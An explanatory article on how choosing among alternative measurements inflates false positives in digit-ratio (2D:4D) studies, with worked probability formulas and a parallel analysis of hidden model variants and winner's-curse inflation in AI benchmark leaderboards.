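# Selective reporting among alternative measurements in digit-ratio research and in AI evaluation

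## The finger-length ratio, the ways of measuring it, and the ways a result can be selected

The digit ratio is the length of the index finger divided by the length of the ring finger on the same hand. Researchers also write it as 2D:4D, because anatomists count the thumb as the first digit. An index finger of 72 mm and a ring finger of 75 mm give a ratio of 72/75, or 0.96. Men have slightly lower ratios than women on average. In a BBC internet survey, more than 240,000 people reported their own finger lengths. The right-hand averages were 0.984 for men and 0.994 for women, and the distributions overlapped. For a hand with a 75 mm ring finger, that difference of 0.01 means the index finger is 0.75 mm longer or shorter.

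A German anatomist described the sex difference in the 1870s, but it received little attention until 1998, when the biologist John Manning and his colleagues measured the hands of patients at a fertility clinic in Liverpool. Men with higher ratios tended to have less testosterone in their blood and poorer sperm. The group also found the sex difference in children as young as two, long before puberty, and inferred that it arises in the womb under the influence of testosterone and oestrogen. Many psychologists and physicians wanted a way to measure prenatal hormones because they suspect that these hormones shape the brain and later behaviour. Drawing blood from an early fetus can endanger the pregnancy, whereas measuring an adult's fingers costs very little. By 2019 researchers had published more than 1,400 papers linking the ratio to various attributes. Šebánková and Flegr (2024), in *The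 Digit Ratio*, an encyclopaedia chapter on the method's problems, list spatial ability, aggression, risk-taking, success in sport, autism, breast cancer and infertility among the reported correlates. They regard the link with prenatal hormones as unproven.

A person has no single digit ratio, because the ratio depends on where the measurer decides each finger begins and ends. This difficulty is more basic than any question about hormones.

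### Measuring a finger

Manning's group began by measuring fingers directly on the palm side, using a caliper to find the distance from the fingertip to the crease where the finger meets the palm. That crease does not sit over the same point of the bone in every finger. Kumar, Voracek and Singh (2019), in *Differential Placing of Flexion Creases Contributes to Sex Differences*, measured the right hands of 100 college students in northern India from both sides. The palm-side length of the index finger was 71% of its back-of-hand length in men and 73% in women; for the ring finger, it was about 70% in both sexes. A woman's index finger therefore looks a little longer from the palm partly because its crease lies closer to the wrist. A second sample of 200 students showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap.

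Measuring along the back of the hand avoids the creases. The participant bends the fingers at a right angle to the palm, usually over the edge of a table, and the researcher measures from the fingertip to the knuckle, where the first finger bone begins. These lengths are nearly 30 mm greater than palm-side lengths, the ring finger gains more than the index finger, and the ratio drops. The ratio may also lose its sex difference. Dividing the average lengths from the first Indian sample gives palm-side ratios of 0.955 for men and 0.968 for women, but back-of-hand ratios of 0.936 for men and 0.928 for women, which reverses the difference. In the second sample, the difference kept its usual direction but shrank from 0.016 to 0.004. The same team had met this problem two years earlier in *Sexual Dimorphism in Digit Ratios Derived from Dorsal Digit Length* (Kumar, Voracek and Singh, 2017), which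 used back-of-hand measurements from two groups of adults and one of kindergarten children and found sex differences only in ratios that include the little finger.

Photocopies and scans are now the most common method because they are quick and leave a record that a second person can measure. The participant lays the hand palm down on the glass, and the researcher measures from crease to fingertip on the image. This method uses the same landmarks as the palm-side method but gives different values. Manning, Fink and colleagues (2005) compared the two on the same people in *Photocopies Yield Lower Digit Ratios (2D:4D) Than Direct Finger Measurements*. Among 50 men recruited without regard to sexual orientation, the right ring finger measured 0.92 mm longer on the photocopy than on the hand while the index finger hardly changed, which lowered the right ratio by 0.012. That shift is larger than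 the sex difference in the BBC survey. Among 70 women the right ratio did not shift appreciably. Photocopying therefore widened the gap between the sexes, from 0.43 to 0.75 standard deviations on the right hand and from 0.19 to 0.56 on the left. The left-hand difference was statistically significant with photocopies but not with calipers, where chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

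Manning and colleagues guessed that the fat pad at the fingertip curves away from the glass and distorts the flat image, by an amount that varies with finger and sex, but they knew of no way to measure this. *Meta-analysis of digit ratio 2D:4D shows greater sex difference* (Hönekopp and Watson, 2010) pooled 116 samples with about 25,000 people and confirmed at least the wider pattern that methods that distort soft tissue yield a larger sex difference than methods that do not. Some researchers try to limit the distortion by telling participants to rest their hands on the scanner without pressing, as in *College-aged women in the United States that play overhand throwing sports*. Comparisons have not all agreed on the direction of the shift, but *Direct Versus Indirect Measurement of Digit Ratio (2D:4D)* (Ribeiro, Neave and colleagues, 2016) reviewed a decade of dispute and concluded that direct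 measurement tends to give the higher ratio.

Finger length on an X-ray is usually measured from the base of the first finger bone, which lies inside the palm below the crease, to the tip of the last. *A Comparison of Measurement Methods and Sexual Dimorphism for Digit Ratio (2D:4D)* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2013) compared three methods in 128 men and 122 women, all Han Chinese students aged 18 to 20: calipers on the palm side, X-ray of the bone alone, and X-ray of the bone plus the flesh at the fingertip. In the table, t is the difference between the sexes divided by its standard error. With samples of this size, values above about 2 or below about -2 count as significant.

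| Method | Left ratio, men / women | t, left | Right ratio, men / women | t, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calipers, crease to fingertip | 0.96 / 0.97 | −1.21 | 0.95 / 0.96 | −3.27 |
| X-ray, bone only | 0.92 / 0.93 | −4.56 | 0.92 / 0.93 | −5.43 |
| X-ray, bone and fingertip flesh | 0.92 / 0.93 | −4.41 | 0.92 / 0.93 | −3.99 |

The ratio fell from about 0.96 to 0.92 because calipers and X-rays use different landmarks. In men's left hands, moving from crease to bone added 10.5 mm to the average index finger and 14.9 mm to the average ring finger. The fingertip flesh was about 3 mm thick in both sexes, which is evidence that it did not cause the sex difference. With the same 250 students, a team using only calipers would have reported a sex difference on the right hand alone, while a team using X-rays would have reported one on both hands. X-rays do not always give the stronger result. Kumar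 and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Manning's group, also on one set of hands, in which the sex difference appeared in measurements of the palm side but not of the bones.

The cheapest method is to ask participants to measure their own fingers with a ruler, from crease to fingertip, and type in the lengths. The BBC survey used this method, which is how it became so large. Hönekopp and Watson estimated the reliability of its ratios (the share of the variation that reflects real differences between people, not error) at 46% of the reliability that trained measurers achieve. This error multiplies a correlation by the square root of that figure, about 0.68, so correlations in the BBC data are roughly a third smaller than they would be with expert measurement. Self-reports also contain some extreme values, and researchers have to decide where to cut them off. Šebánková and Flegr suspect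 that some men and women also bias their measurements towards what they expect to find.

### From finger lengths to an analysis

After measuring the fingers on both hands, the researcher must still choose which ratio to analyse. The common options are the right ratio, the left ratio, the mean of the two, and the difference ratio (right minus left). Each has a rationale. Hönekopp and Watson suggest that the right ratio may be the better hormonal marker because the sex difference is larger in the right hand. Šebánková and Flegr note that soft tissue differs between the hands, which might explain why some traits are associated with the left ratio instead. The researcher can then analyse men, women, or everyone together.

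Researchers can also choose which shape of relationship to test for. *Digit ratio (2D: 4D), dominance, reproductive success, asymmetry, and sociosexuality* (Manning and Fink, 2008) reported U-shaped relationships between the digit ratio and bodily asymmetry in the BBC data. An analysis that fits only a straight line can miss a U-shaped relationship, while one that adds the square of the ratio can detect it. Researchers also choose which variables to control for, since finger length is related to body size, which is related to many other traits. *The Left Hand Second to Fourth Digit Ratio (2D:4D) Does Not Discriminate* (Peeters and Claessens, 2012) compared 129 gymnasts from the 1987 world championships with 129 sedentary girls of the same age. Their left-hand ratios were 0.921 and 0.924, and the difference was not significant with or without adjustment for skeletal age, height, weight and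 build. Other choices seem to have affected results elsewhere in sports research. According to the same paper, earlier studies had found a link with sporting ability only in the right ratio, only in the left, only in the mean, or only in the difference ratio, and sometimes in only one sex. Either biology or chance could explain some of this variation.

A specification is one complete set of such choices, and even a simple study has many. In *Giving science the finger*, Smoliga, Fogaca and colleagues (2021) took photocopies and X-rays of the hands of 176 adults and compared their digit ratios with, among other things, the rank of a randomly dealt poker hand. For the poker outcome alone, two imaging methods, four ratios and three groups of people (men, women, everyone) make 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 specifications. Allowing either a straight line or a squared term doubles this to 48, and running each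 analysis with or without a control for height doubles it again to 96. The team also recorded bone mineral content, bone mineral density and body fat, so a researcher free to choose the outcome as well would have 384. Any of these could produce a significant result, although they are far from independent tests, because a person's right and left ratios resemble each other and the mean combines them.

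### Chance, selection and the remedies

A p-value is the probability of obtaining a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. It is not the probability that the effect is real. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes a single test that the researcher would have run whatever the data looked like.

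A false positive is a significant result where no real effect exists. At the 0.05 threshold, one planned test of a non-existent effect produces a false positive about one time in twenty, even when the researchers do nothing wrong. The risk rises when they can choose among several results.

Selective reporting means computing several results and publishing or stressing only some of them, chosen by how they came out. The psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn gave the best-known demonstration in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They reported that undergraduates who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who had heard another tune. The data were genuine, but the first account left out a third song and most of the questions the team had asked participants. A whole study can also go unreported because of its result.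 Šebánková and Flegr point out that researchers may not write up a null result, particularly when a journal charges them to publish and its reviewers prefer positive findings.

*The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, describes a less visible way of selecting a result. Forking paths are the many defensible analyses open to a researcher. If the data influence which one the researcher runs, the result is biased, even if the researcher runs no others. Suppose someone plots digit ratios against aggression, notices a slope among the men's right hands, thinks of a sensible hormonal reason for it, and tests only that relationship. Had the slope appeared among the women, the researcher would have tested the women instead. The p-value does not account for the tests that different data would have prompted.

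A researcher who withholds eleven of twelve results knows that the eleven exist, and an auditor with access to the researcher's computer could find them. A researcher who chose one analysis after looking at the data has no other results to report and can truthfully say so. Disclosing every test therefore solves the first problem but not the second.

Both routes also exaggerate the size of effects, even when the effects are real. The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true value of what it measures, because it probably ranks highest partly by luck. This is called the winner's curse.

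In specification-curve analysis, or multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every reasonable specification instead of choosing one, orders the estimates from smallest to largest, and shows beneath each estimate the choices that produced it. A reader can then see whether an effect appears in all of them or only, say, for left hands on photocopies. People still have to agree on which specifications are reasonable, and including many poor ones can hide a real effect.

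Preregistration is a public, dated commitment to hypotheses, measures and analyses made before the results are known. Researchers usually post it on a site such as the Open Science Framework. Šebánková and Flegr recommend it for digit-ratio work because it lets others check how many tests a study involved. Its value depends on how specific it is. For example, a plan to test whether "the digit ratio" predicts aggression doesn't specify which hand to measure, which imaging method to use or which group of people to study.

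The same terms apply to tests of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare models. An evaluation harness is the software and settings that give a model the tasks and tools and score its answers. Elicitation means adjusting the prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance. A hidden variant is a version or run of a model that somebody scored privately and never reported.

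## How much choosing among several correlated results inflates the one reported

When no real effect exists, a test at the 0.05 threshold correctly finds nothing 95% of the time. Two independent tests both find nothing with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, so at least one of them gives a false positive 9.75% of the time. For m independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

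| Independent tests (m) | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 8 | 33.7% |
| 16 | 56.0% |

A researcher who runs 16 such tests is more likely than not to get a significant result, even if there is no real effect. If the 96 specifications for the poker-hand outcome in the study by Smoliga and colleagues were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.3%. The specifications are correlated, so the actual chance is lower.

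### Why correlated measures inflate less

Suppose the right-hand ratios in a sample correlate with aggression scores by chance. People with a high right-hand ratio tend to have a high left-hand ratio too, so the left-hand ratios will often correlate with aggression as well. The false positives therefore tend to occur in the same samples, and fewer samples contain at least one than if the two ratios were independent. If everyone's two hands had identical ratios, testing the second hand would leave the share of samples with a false positive at 5%.

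Correlation between measures limits the inflation less than most people would guess. In the same paper as their Beatles experiment, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments with no real difference between two groups. In each, they tested two outcome measures correlated at 0.5 and the average of the two, much as a digit-ratio researcher might try the right, left and mean ratios. At least one test was significant in 9.5% of the experiments, almost the rate for two independent tests. Without the average, the rate would be about 9.1%, because two measures correlated at 0.5 seldom both reach significance by chance. The average adds a little because two measures that both narrowly miss the threshold in the same direction can have an average that passes it.

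The rate rises further with more measures. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, found a false-positive rate of roughly 40% when a researcher could choose among ten uncorrelated outcomes, which agrees with the formula. The rate fell as the correlation between outcomes rose, but it was no lower with samples of 300 than with samples of 30. They found a comparable effect when the researcher kept one outcome and chose among predictors in a regression, which is closer to testing several digit ratios against one trait. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, put the rate at 34% for ten measures correlated at 0.2, using one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction.

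The correlation between people's right-hand and left-hand digit ratios varies between studies. *No relationship between the digit ratios (2D:4D) and salivary testosterone change*, a study of men who exercised, reports standard deviations of 0.030 for the right ratio, 0.032 for the left and 0.024 for right minus left. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so these figures imply a correlation of about 0.7. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, cites two studies with lower correlations: 0.46 among 73 students on a programming course and 0.11 among 112 children aged five and six. The right-hand ratio correlated significantly with course grades in the first study and with attention in the second, but the left-hand ratio did not in either. García‐Pérez tested whether the right-hand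 and left-hand correlations with the outcome differed, and found no significant difference in either study (p = 0.46 and p = 0.33). A significant result in only one hand is therefore weak evidence that the two ratios relate differently to the outcome.

If the right and left digit ratios correlate at 0.7 and a trait is unrelated to either, testing both ratios gives at least one false positive about 8.3% of the time. Adding the mean and the difference ratio raises this to about 12%, the same as 2.6 independent tests. Most of the increase comes from the difference ratio, right minus left. If the two hands' ratios vary by the same amount, the difference is uncorrelated with their mean, however strongly they correlate with each other, so testing it is almost an independent test. Testing men and women separately gives two independent sets of results because the samples share no participants. Testing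 all four ratios in each sex gives at least one false positive about 23% of the time, even without any tests on the pooled sample.

Measurement error makes the inflation worse by weakening the correlation between alternative measurements. In *Digit ratio (2D:4D) and maternal testosterone-to-estradiol ratio measured in early pregnancy*, a study of children aged about 15 months, direct and photocopy measurements of the same hands were uncorrelated. Repeat measurements agreed poorly when taken directly (0.44 for the right ratio and 0.61 for the left, where 1 is perfect agreement) and much better when taken from photocopies (0.83 and 0.89). The two methods should have been nearly redundant, but so much of the variation was error that they were close to independent. A researcher who could pick between them after seeing the results would gain almost a full extra try.

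### The largest of several equally correlated scores

Comparing tests two at a time becomes unwieldy when there are many of them. A one-factor model simplifies the problem by assuming that all k scores are equally correlated, and by splitting each score into a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own:

X_i = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · ε_i

Here ρ is the correlation between any two scores, and Z and the ε's are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For several runs of an AI model on one benchmark, Z could represent luck in which questions the benchmark contains, since the same questions are hard in every run, and ε_i could represent luck in run i. Each score has variance ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, and any two have covariance ρ.

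To find how often the largest score passes a threshold c, first hold Z at a fixed value z. A score X_i stays below c exactly when its own part, ε_i, is below (c − √ρ·z) / √(1 − ρ). Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The ε's are independent, so the probability that all k scores stay below c is Φ of that fraction, raised to the power k. Averaging over the possible values of Z and subtracting from 1 gives

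P(largest > c) = 1 − E[ Φ( (c − √ρ·Z) / √(1 − ρ) )^k ]

where E means the average over Z.

If the tries are independent, ρ is 0, Z drops out, and the formula becomes 1 − Φ(c)^k. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 in 5% of cases, so setting c to 1.645 reproduces the table of independent tests. As the tries become identical, ρ approaches 1, and the fraction tends to plus infinity when Z is below c and minus infinity when Z is above it. Φ then tends to 1 or 0, and raising either to the power k doesn't change it, so the chance is 5% for any k. For example, running a model a thousand times on the same questions, with no randomness in its answers, counts as only one try.

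Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, apply this formula to leaderboards, which are public rankings of AI models by benchmark score. They imagine a developer who privately scores k variants of a model, submits the best one and claims that it beats a particular rival. The relevant correlation is the one between the variants' leads over that rival. Even if all the scores are independent, the leads are correlated at 0.5, because an unluckily low score for the rival increases every lead at once. In general, the correlation between leads is

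r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b))

where ρ_w is the correlation between two variants and ρ_b the correlation between a variant and the rival. Yang and Chen estimated ρ_b at 0.5 for models from different developers on one public leaderboard. At that value r is simply equal to ρ_w.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival, because the variants' true abilities are unknown. A variant that is truly worse is less likely to produce a misleading lead, and if any variant is better, the developer does have a better model. Under these assumptions, Yang and Chen calculated how large a lead must be, in standard errors, to be significant when 27 variants were tried. They chose 27 because Meta reportedly tested that many versions of Llama 4 privately on a different leaderboard.

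| Correlation between variants | Lead needed | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

A developer with one variant would need a lead of 1.645, and a developer with 27 independent variants would need about 2.9. Correlation among the variants lowers the lead needed, but even at a correlation of 0.86 the lead has to be 40% larger than for one variant.

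An outsider usually knows neither the number of variants nor their correlation, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each assumed correlation. In one of their illustrations, a lead remains significant for up to 17 variants if every pair correlates at 0.56 or more, but not for 27. This does not estimate how many variants the developer tried. The assumed correlation must be the lowest between any pair, not the average. Twenty near-copies and one very different model have a high average correlation, but the different model still gives the developer a second chance at a lucky score. The guarantee covers only a fixed set of variants, so it does not apply if the developer builds each new variant after seeing how the last one scored on the benchmark.

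The correlation between results depends on how they are combined and what is treated as random. Yang and Chen took five versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, each with different additional training, and scored them on two benchmarks: MMLU, with 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems. The versions' answers correlated at about 0.90 across all the questions pooled together, but at only 0.46 under the leaderboard formula, which averages the accuracies on the two benchmarks with equal weight. GSM8K had under 9% of the questions but supplied 91% of the noise in that average, because accuracy on a small benchmark is less precise, and the versions were much less alike on GSM8K. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects as the random sample, instead of its individual questions, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.92. Two analysts could therefore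 both describe the versions as "highly correlated" and need quite different corrections.

### The winner's curse in a benchmark score

The same model also gives the average size of the overstatement when someone reports the highest of k scores. All the scores share Z, so choosing among them cannot make Z any larger. Only the individual parts matter. If the settings are equally good and each score has standard error s, the expected overstatement is

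s · √(1 − ρ) · m_k

where m_k is the average of the largest of k independent standard normal values. It is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

If a model's true success rate on a 500-task benchmark is 70%, the standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. Suppose the developer tries ten equally good settings of the evaluation harness, with scores correlated at 0.5, and reports the highest score. The expected overstatement is 2.05 × √0.5 × 1.54, or about 2.2 points, so the reported score will average about 72.2%. The next table gives the overstatement in points for other numbers of settings and other correlations.

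| Settings tried | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few settings tried. At a correlation of 0.5, going from one setting to ten adds 2.2 points to the reported result, and going from ten to a hundred adds only another 1.4.

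An overstatement of 2.2 points is smaller than the usual 95% margin of error, which is about 4 points either way here, but it matters more in a ranking. Suppose a rival model also has a true score of 70%, and its developer runs it once and gets a score that is equally correlated with the other ten. Each of the eleven scores is then equally likely to be the highest. Ignoring ties, the developer who tried ten settings ranks first 91% of the time, even though the two models are equally good.

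### Noise and real differences between settings

So far the settings have been equally good, so the best score has won only by luck, but in practice some settings are better than others. For example, a prompt that tells the model which answer format the scoring software accepts may raise its success rate on every set of tasks. That setting then gets the highest score mostly because it works better, so there is little luck to correct for.

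Choosing the higher of two settings' scores inflates the result less when one setting is truly better. With the same 500 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the higher score overstates the chosen setting's true rate by an average of 0.8 points if the settings are equally good, 0.5 points if one is truly 2 points better, and less than 0.05 points if it is truly 5 points better. With a 5-point gap, noise hardly ever changes which setting scores higher.

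A comparison can mislead even when both scores are accurate, if one model was tuned more than the other. Suppose model A succeeds on 70% of tasks with a default prompt and 76% with a better one, while model B would succeed on 73% and 79% with the same two prompts. If A's developer searches for the better prompt but tests B only with the default, the report will show A ahead by 76% to 73%, although B is better with either prompt. Repeating the test on 500 new tasks would on average give the same result, so fresh data does not correct this error, although it does correct the overstatement caused by noise. A fair comparison requires putting as much effort into tuning B as into tuning A.

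Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define the target of evaluation as the expected performance of a whole procedure, rather than the winning prompt's score: search for good settings for a model with a fixed budget, then use whatever the search returns on new tasks. Each model then has a curve of expected performance against search budget, and models should be compared at the same budget. They use "winner's curse" for the gap between the winning score during the search and the procedure's performance on new tasks.

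Their method estimates performance after the search has finished. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of settings, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two. In each split, one part determines how much weight each setting gets and the other supplies the scores, so no task is used both to choose a setting and to grade it. In tests with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned setting beat the default.

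In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a setting that scores 75% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 70%, so the estimate is close to the average of the shortlist. That average may be well below the performance of the one setting a developer would use, and they acknowledge that the two can differ. Their confidence intervals treat the completed search and its shortlist as fixed, so the intervals do not reflect how much the result would vary if the developer searched again.

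### Selecting for significance and selecting for the highest score

Digit-ratio researchers who report selectively choose results that pass a significance threshold, and a correlation in either direction may do if they can explain it. AI developers who report selectively choose the highest score, which doesn't have to pass any threshold, so the resulting error is always in the model's favour.

In a sample of 100 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.20 to reach p < 0.05. If the true correlation is 0.05, every significant result in the right direction overstates it roughly fourfold or more. With 1,000 people, the minimum falls to about 0.06, so the exaggeration is smaller. But a larger sample does not reduce the chance of a false positive when the true correlation is zero. That chance depends on how many tests are run and how correlated they are.

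Selecting for significance also makes real effects easier to detect, and Ulrich and Miller argue that this offsets much of the harm. If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a 5% false positive rate and a 20% chance of detecting a true effect, one planned test of each hypothesis yields 45 false positives and 20 true ones. If trying several analyses doubles both rates, to 10% and 40%, the researchers get 90 false positives and 40 true ones. In both cases, 69% of the positive results are false. Ulrich and Miller conclude that replications fail mainly because true effects are rare in some fields, and that selection within studies contributes less.

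The argument is weaker when the original studies already detect 90% of true effects, because selection can then add few true positives. Raising detection to 95% while doubling the false positives would increase the false share of significant results from a third to almost half. If a field has no true effects, all its significant results are false, and selection produces more of them. Ulrich and Miller also considered no more than eight attempts per study, whereas even the simplest count for the poker-hand outcome gave 24. They do not defend selective reporting. How much selection has distorted the digit-ratio literature thus depends partly on how many of the proposed links are real, which is disputed.

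For benchmark scores, the overstatement shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With 2,000 tasks instead of 500, the standard error halves and the expected overstatement from ten equally good settings falls from 2.2 points to 1.1. But the developer with ten tries still finishes ahead of an equally good rival ten times in eleven, though by a smaller margin, so the larger benchmark doesn't help a reader who looks only at which model came first.

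## The view that digit-ratio findings come from selection among measurements

Researchers have linked the digit ratio to cancer, autism, artistic ability, sumo wrestling and the risk of video-game addiction. Critics often begin by doubting that the lengths of two fingers could indicate so much, especially when nobody has firmly established that the ratio reflects hormone exposure in the womb. They think it is simpler to suppose that researchers have so many ratios, methods and groups to choose from that they will keep finding significant results even if most of the proposed links don't exist. One study might find a link in the right hand and the next in the left.

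In the mildest form of this view, researchers report all their results but emphasize the significant ones. In the harshest, they measure the same hands by several techniques and never mention the ones that gave no significant result. A careful reader can correct for misplaced emphasis, but not for results that were left out.

### An early warning

In *Sex hormones and finger length* (2004), published six years after Manning's group revived interest in the ratio, Putz, Gaulin and colleagues pointed out that researchers had already measured it in at least four ways, using the right hand, the left hand, the mean of the two or the difference between them. Some had also divided the length of the ring finger by height. They warned that using several of these measures in one study greatly raises the risk of a false positive, and that testing many traits raises it further. They cited a study that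 had compared the ratio with 18 abilities and personality traits in men, in women and in everyone together. Two of the 54 correlations were significant (the paper gives the total as 56, which looks like a slip), and chance alone would produce two or three. Another team had found a link with the faint sounds that the ear emits, but only on the left side in homosexual men, and had not corrected for running 24 tests.

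Their table of earlier findings also shows effects appearing on different hands in different studies. In congenital adrenal hyperplasia, the body overproduces androgens (testosterone and related hormones) before birth, so the hormonal theory predicts a low ratio. Two teams found low ratios in boys with the condition, one only on the right hand and the other only on the left. The results for homosexual men were even less consistent. Of the teams that compared them with other men, one found lower ratios on the left hand only, one found higher ratios on the left hand only, one found lower ratios on both hands, and one found no difference.

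Putz and colleagues noted that most positive findings, apart from those on sexual orientation, came from a single laboratory. They presented this as a sign that differences in method might explain some failed replications, and did not accuse anyone of hiding results.

Putz and colleagues then ran their own tests on 230 male and 120 female students at the University of Pittsburgh. They reported calculating all four ratios and dropping the difference ratio because it did not differ between the sexes. With three ratios, six traits in women and 13 in men, they had 57 correlations, and they printed every one. Five were significant. They had used one-tailed tests but counted significant results in either direction, so chance alone would produce five or six. Three of the five contradicted the theory. For example, women with higher, more feminine ratios did better at mentally rotating shapes, a task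 on which men usually score higher. The other two linked the left-hand ratio to sexual orientation, one in men and one in women, and they took that link seriously because other laboratories had also found it.

If they had published only those two correlations, readers would have seen a prediction confirmed in both men and women. The two results look much weaker next to the other 55.

### Fingers and poker hands

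Smoliga and colleagues made the critics' argument by comparing digit ratios from photocopies and X-rays with randomly dealt poker hands. Between May 2015 and February 2017 they recruited 102 men and 74 women at an American university, none with a history of injury or disease that would affect finger length. They also recorded bone mineral and body fat, which androgens might plausibly influence.

The digit ratio correlated significantly with some of the body measurements, with coefficients between −0.26 and 0.23, but the correlations varied with the participants' sex, the hand and the imaging method. The strongest correlation in the study was between men's right-hand ratio, measured on X-rays, and the rank of the poker hand they had drawn (0.28, P = 0.004). Men with lower ratios, which supposedly indicate more testosterone in the womb, had drawn better poker hands. The team published the study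 in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, where the medical journal prints light-hearted research. They wrote that prenatal testosterone significantly increases good luck in adulthood, and then explained that the link was due to chance.

A random deal cannot depend on anyone's fingers, so readers know that this significant result is a false positive. They couldn't be sure of that in a study of aggression or heart disease. The comparison with the body measurements is also a problem for anyone who trusts the ratio, because biologically plausible outcomes correlated with it no more strongly than the card results did. Those weaker correlations could still be real, because a weak effect would also reach significance for one hand or group but not another.

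The critics' argument explains the poker result less easily than it would explain a P value just below 0.05. Two hands, two imaging methods and two sexes make eight tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one P below 0.05 would be 34%, but the chance of one at 0.004 or lower would be about 3%. The next table also covers 24 and 96 specifications.

| Tests counted for the poker outcome | Chance of at least one P below 0.05 | Chance of at least one P of 0.004 or lower |
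|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 3% |
| 24 | 71% | 9% |
| 96 | 99% | 32% |

Correlation between the tests makes the true chances lower. A standard correction for multiple tests might not have caught the error either. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00625 for eight. The poker result still passes at that threshold, so a reader who knew of all eight tests and corrected for them would still have concluded that men with low digit ratios are lucky at cards. The result fails only with 13 or more tests.

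Smoliga's team either was unusually lucky or had many more than eight chances to find a link in the data. The demonstration itself probably involved some selection, since a study that found no link between fingers and poker would have made a less interesting Christmas article. The paper shows that a digit-ratio study can produce a strong-looking false positive, but a single study can't show how often this happens. The team published its full dataset, so anyone could estimate the rate by shuffling the poker hands among the participants a few thousand times, rerunning all the tests after each shuffle, and counting how often at least one came out significant.

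A result that is improbable in one study is likely to turn up somewhere in a large literature. If researchers had run eight tests of nonexistent effects for each of 1,400 papers, about 45 of those tests would have produced p-values of 0.004 or lower.

### A count of earlier tests

The poker study shows what chance can do, but judging what digit-ratio researchers have done requires counting the tests in their papers. Parslow, Ranehill and colleagues (2019) did this for three kinds of economic behaviour in *The digit ratio (2D:4D) and economic preferences* before reporting their own experiment. The behaviours were willingness to take risks, willingness to compete, and giving in the dictator game, in which one participant decides how much money to share with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Researchers had predicted that people with low ratios would take more risks, compete more and give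 less. As far as Parslow and colleagues knew, nobody had preregistered any of the earlier analyses.

| Behaviour | Tests | Significant as predicted | Significant in the opposite direction | Significant inverse U | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator-game giving | 43 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Risk taking | 109 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 93 |
| Competitiveness | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Of the 162 tests, 133 gave null results. Authors trying to conceal null results would be unlikely to report so many. One of the 18 papers on risk tested three risk scores against three ratios in men, in women and in everyone together, and reported 21 null results and six significant ones. This fits selective emphasis better than outright suppression, at least for the tests within these papers. But Parslow and colleagues did not record which results the authors had stressed in their abstracts and conclusions,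 so the counts are not direct evidence of selective emphasis either.

The results on risk are too lopsided to be due to chance alone. If the ratio were unrelated to risk taking and researchers had reported every test, about three of the 109 tests would have been significant in the predicted direction and about three in the opposite direction. The actual counts were 15 and one. Researchers would have needed about 600 independent tests to get 15 by chance, so about 490 would have gone unreported, including about 14 that were significant in the opposite direction. The tests were not independent, and the paper with 27 tests supplied six of the 15. Without that paper, the nine remaining significant results in the predicted direction would still imply about 360 tests, but the tally would include only 82.

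Choosing the risk measure, control variables or subgroup in light of the data could produce this pattern without anyone hiding hundreds of results. A weak real effect would also produce it. If the true correlation between the ratio and risk taking were −0.07 and every sample had 150 people, about 14 or 15 of 109 tests would be significant in the predicted direction and hardly any in the opposite one. The tally is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but it is evidence against a strong and consistent effect, which would have produced far fewer null results.

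The individual entries on risk are just as ambiguous. Two papers contribute one significant test each. Their authors could have picked their best result, or they could have planned a single test that happened to be significant. One of the larger studies in the tally found two significant results among 664 people in a risk task, which are hard to attribute to a small sample. In the same study, a questionnaire about risk, answered by 704 people, gave two null results. This could mean that the ratio predicts behaviour better than it predicts self-description, or that the result again depended on the choice of outcome measure.

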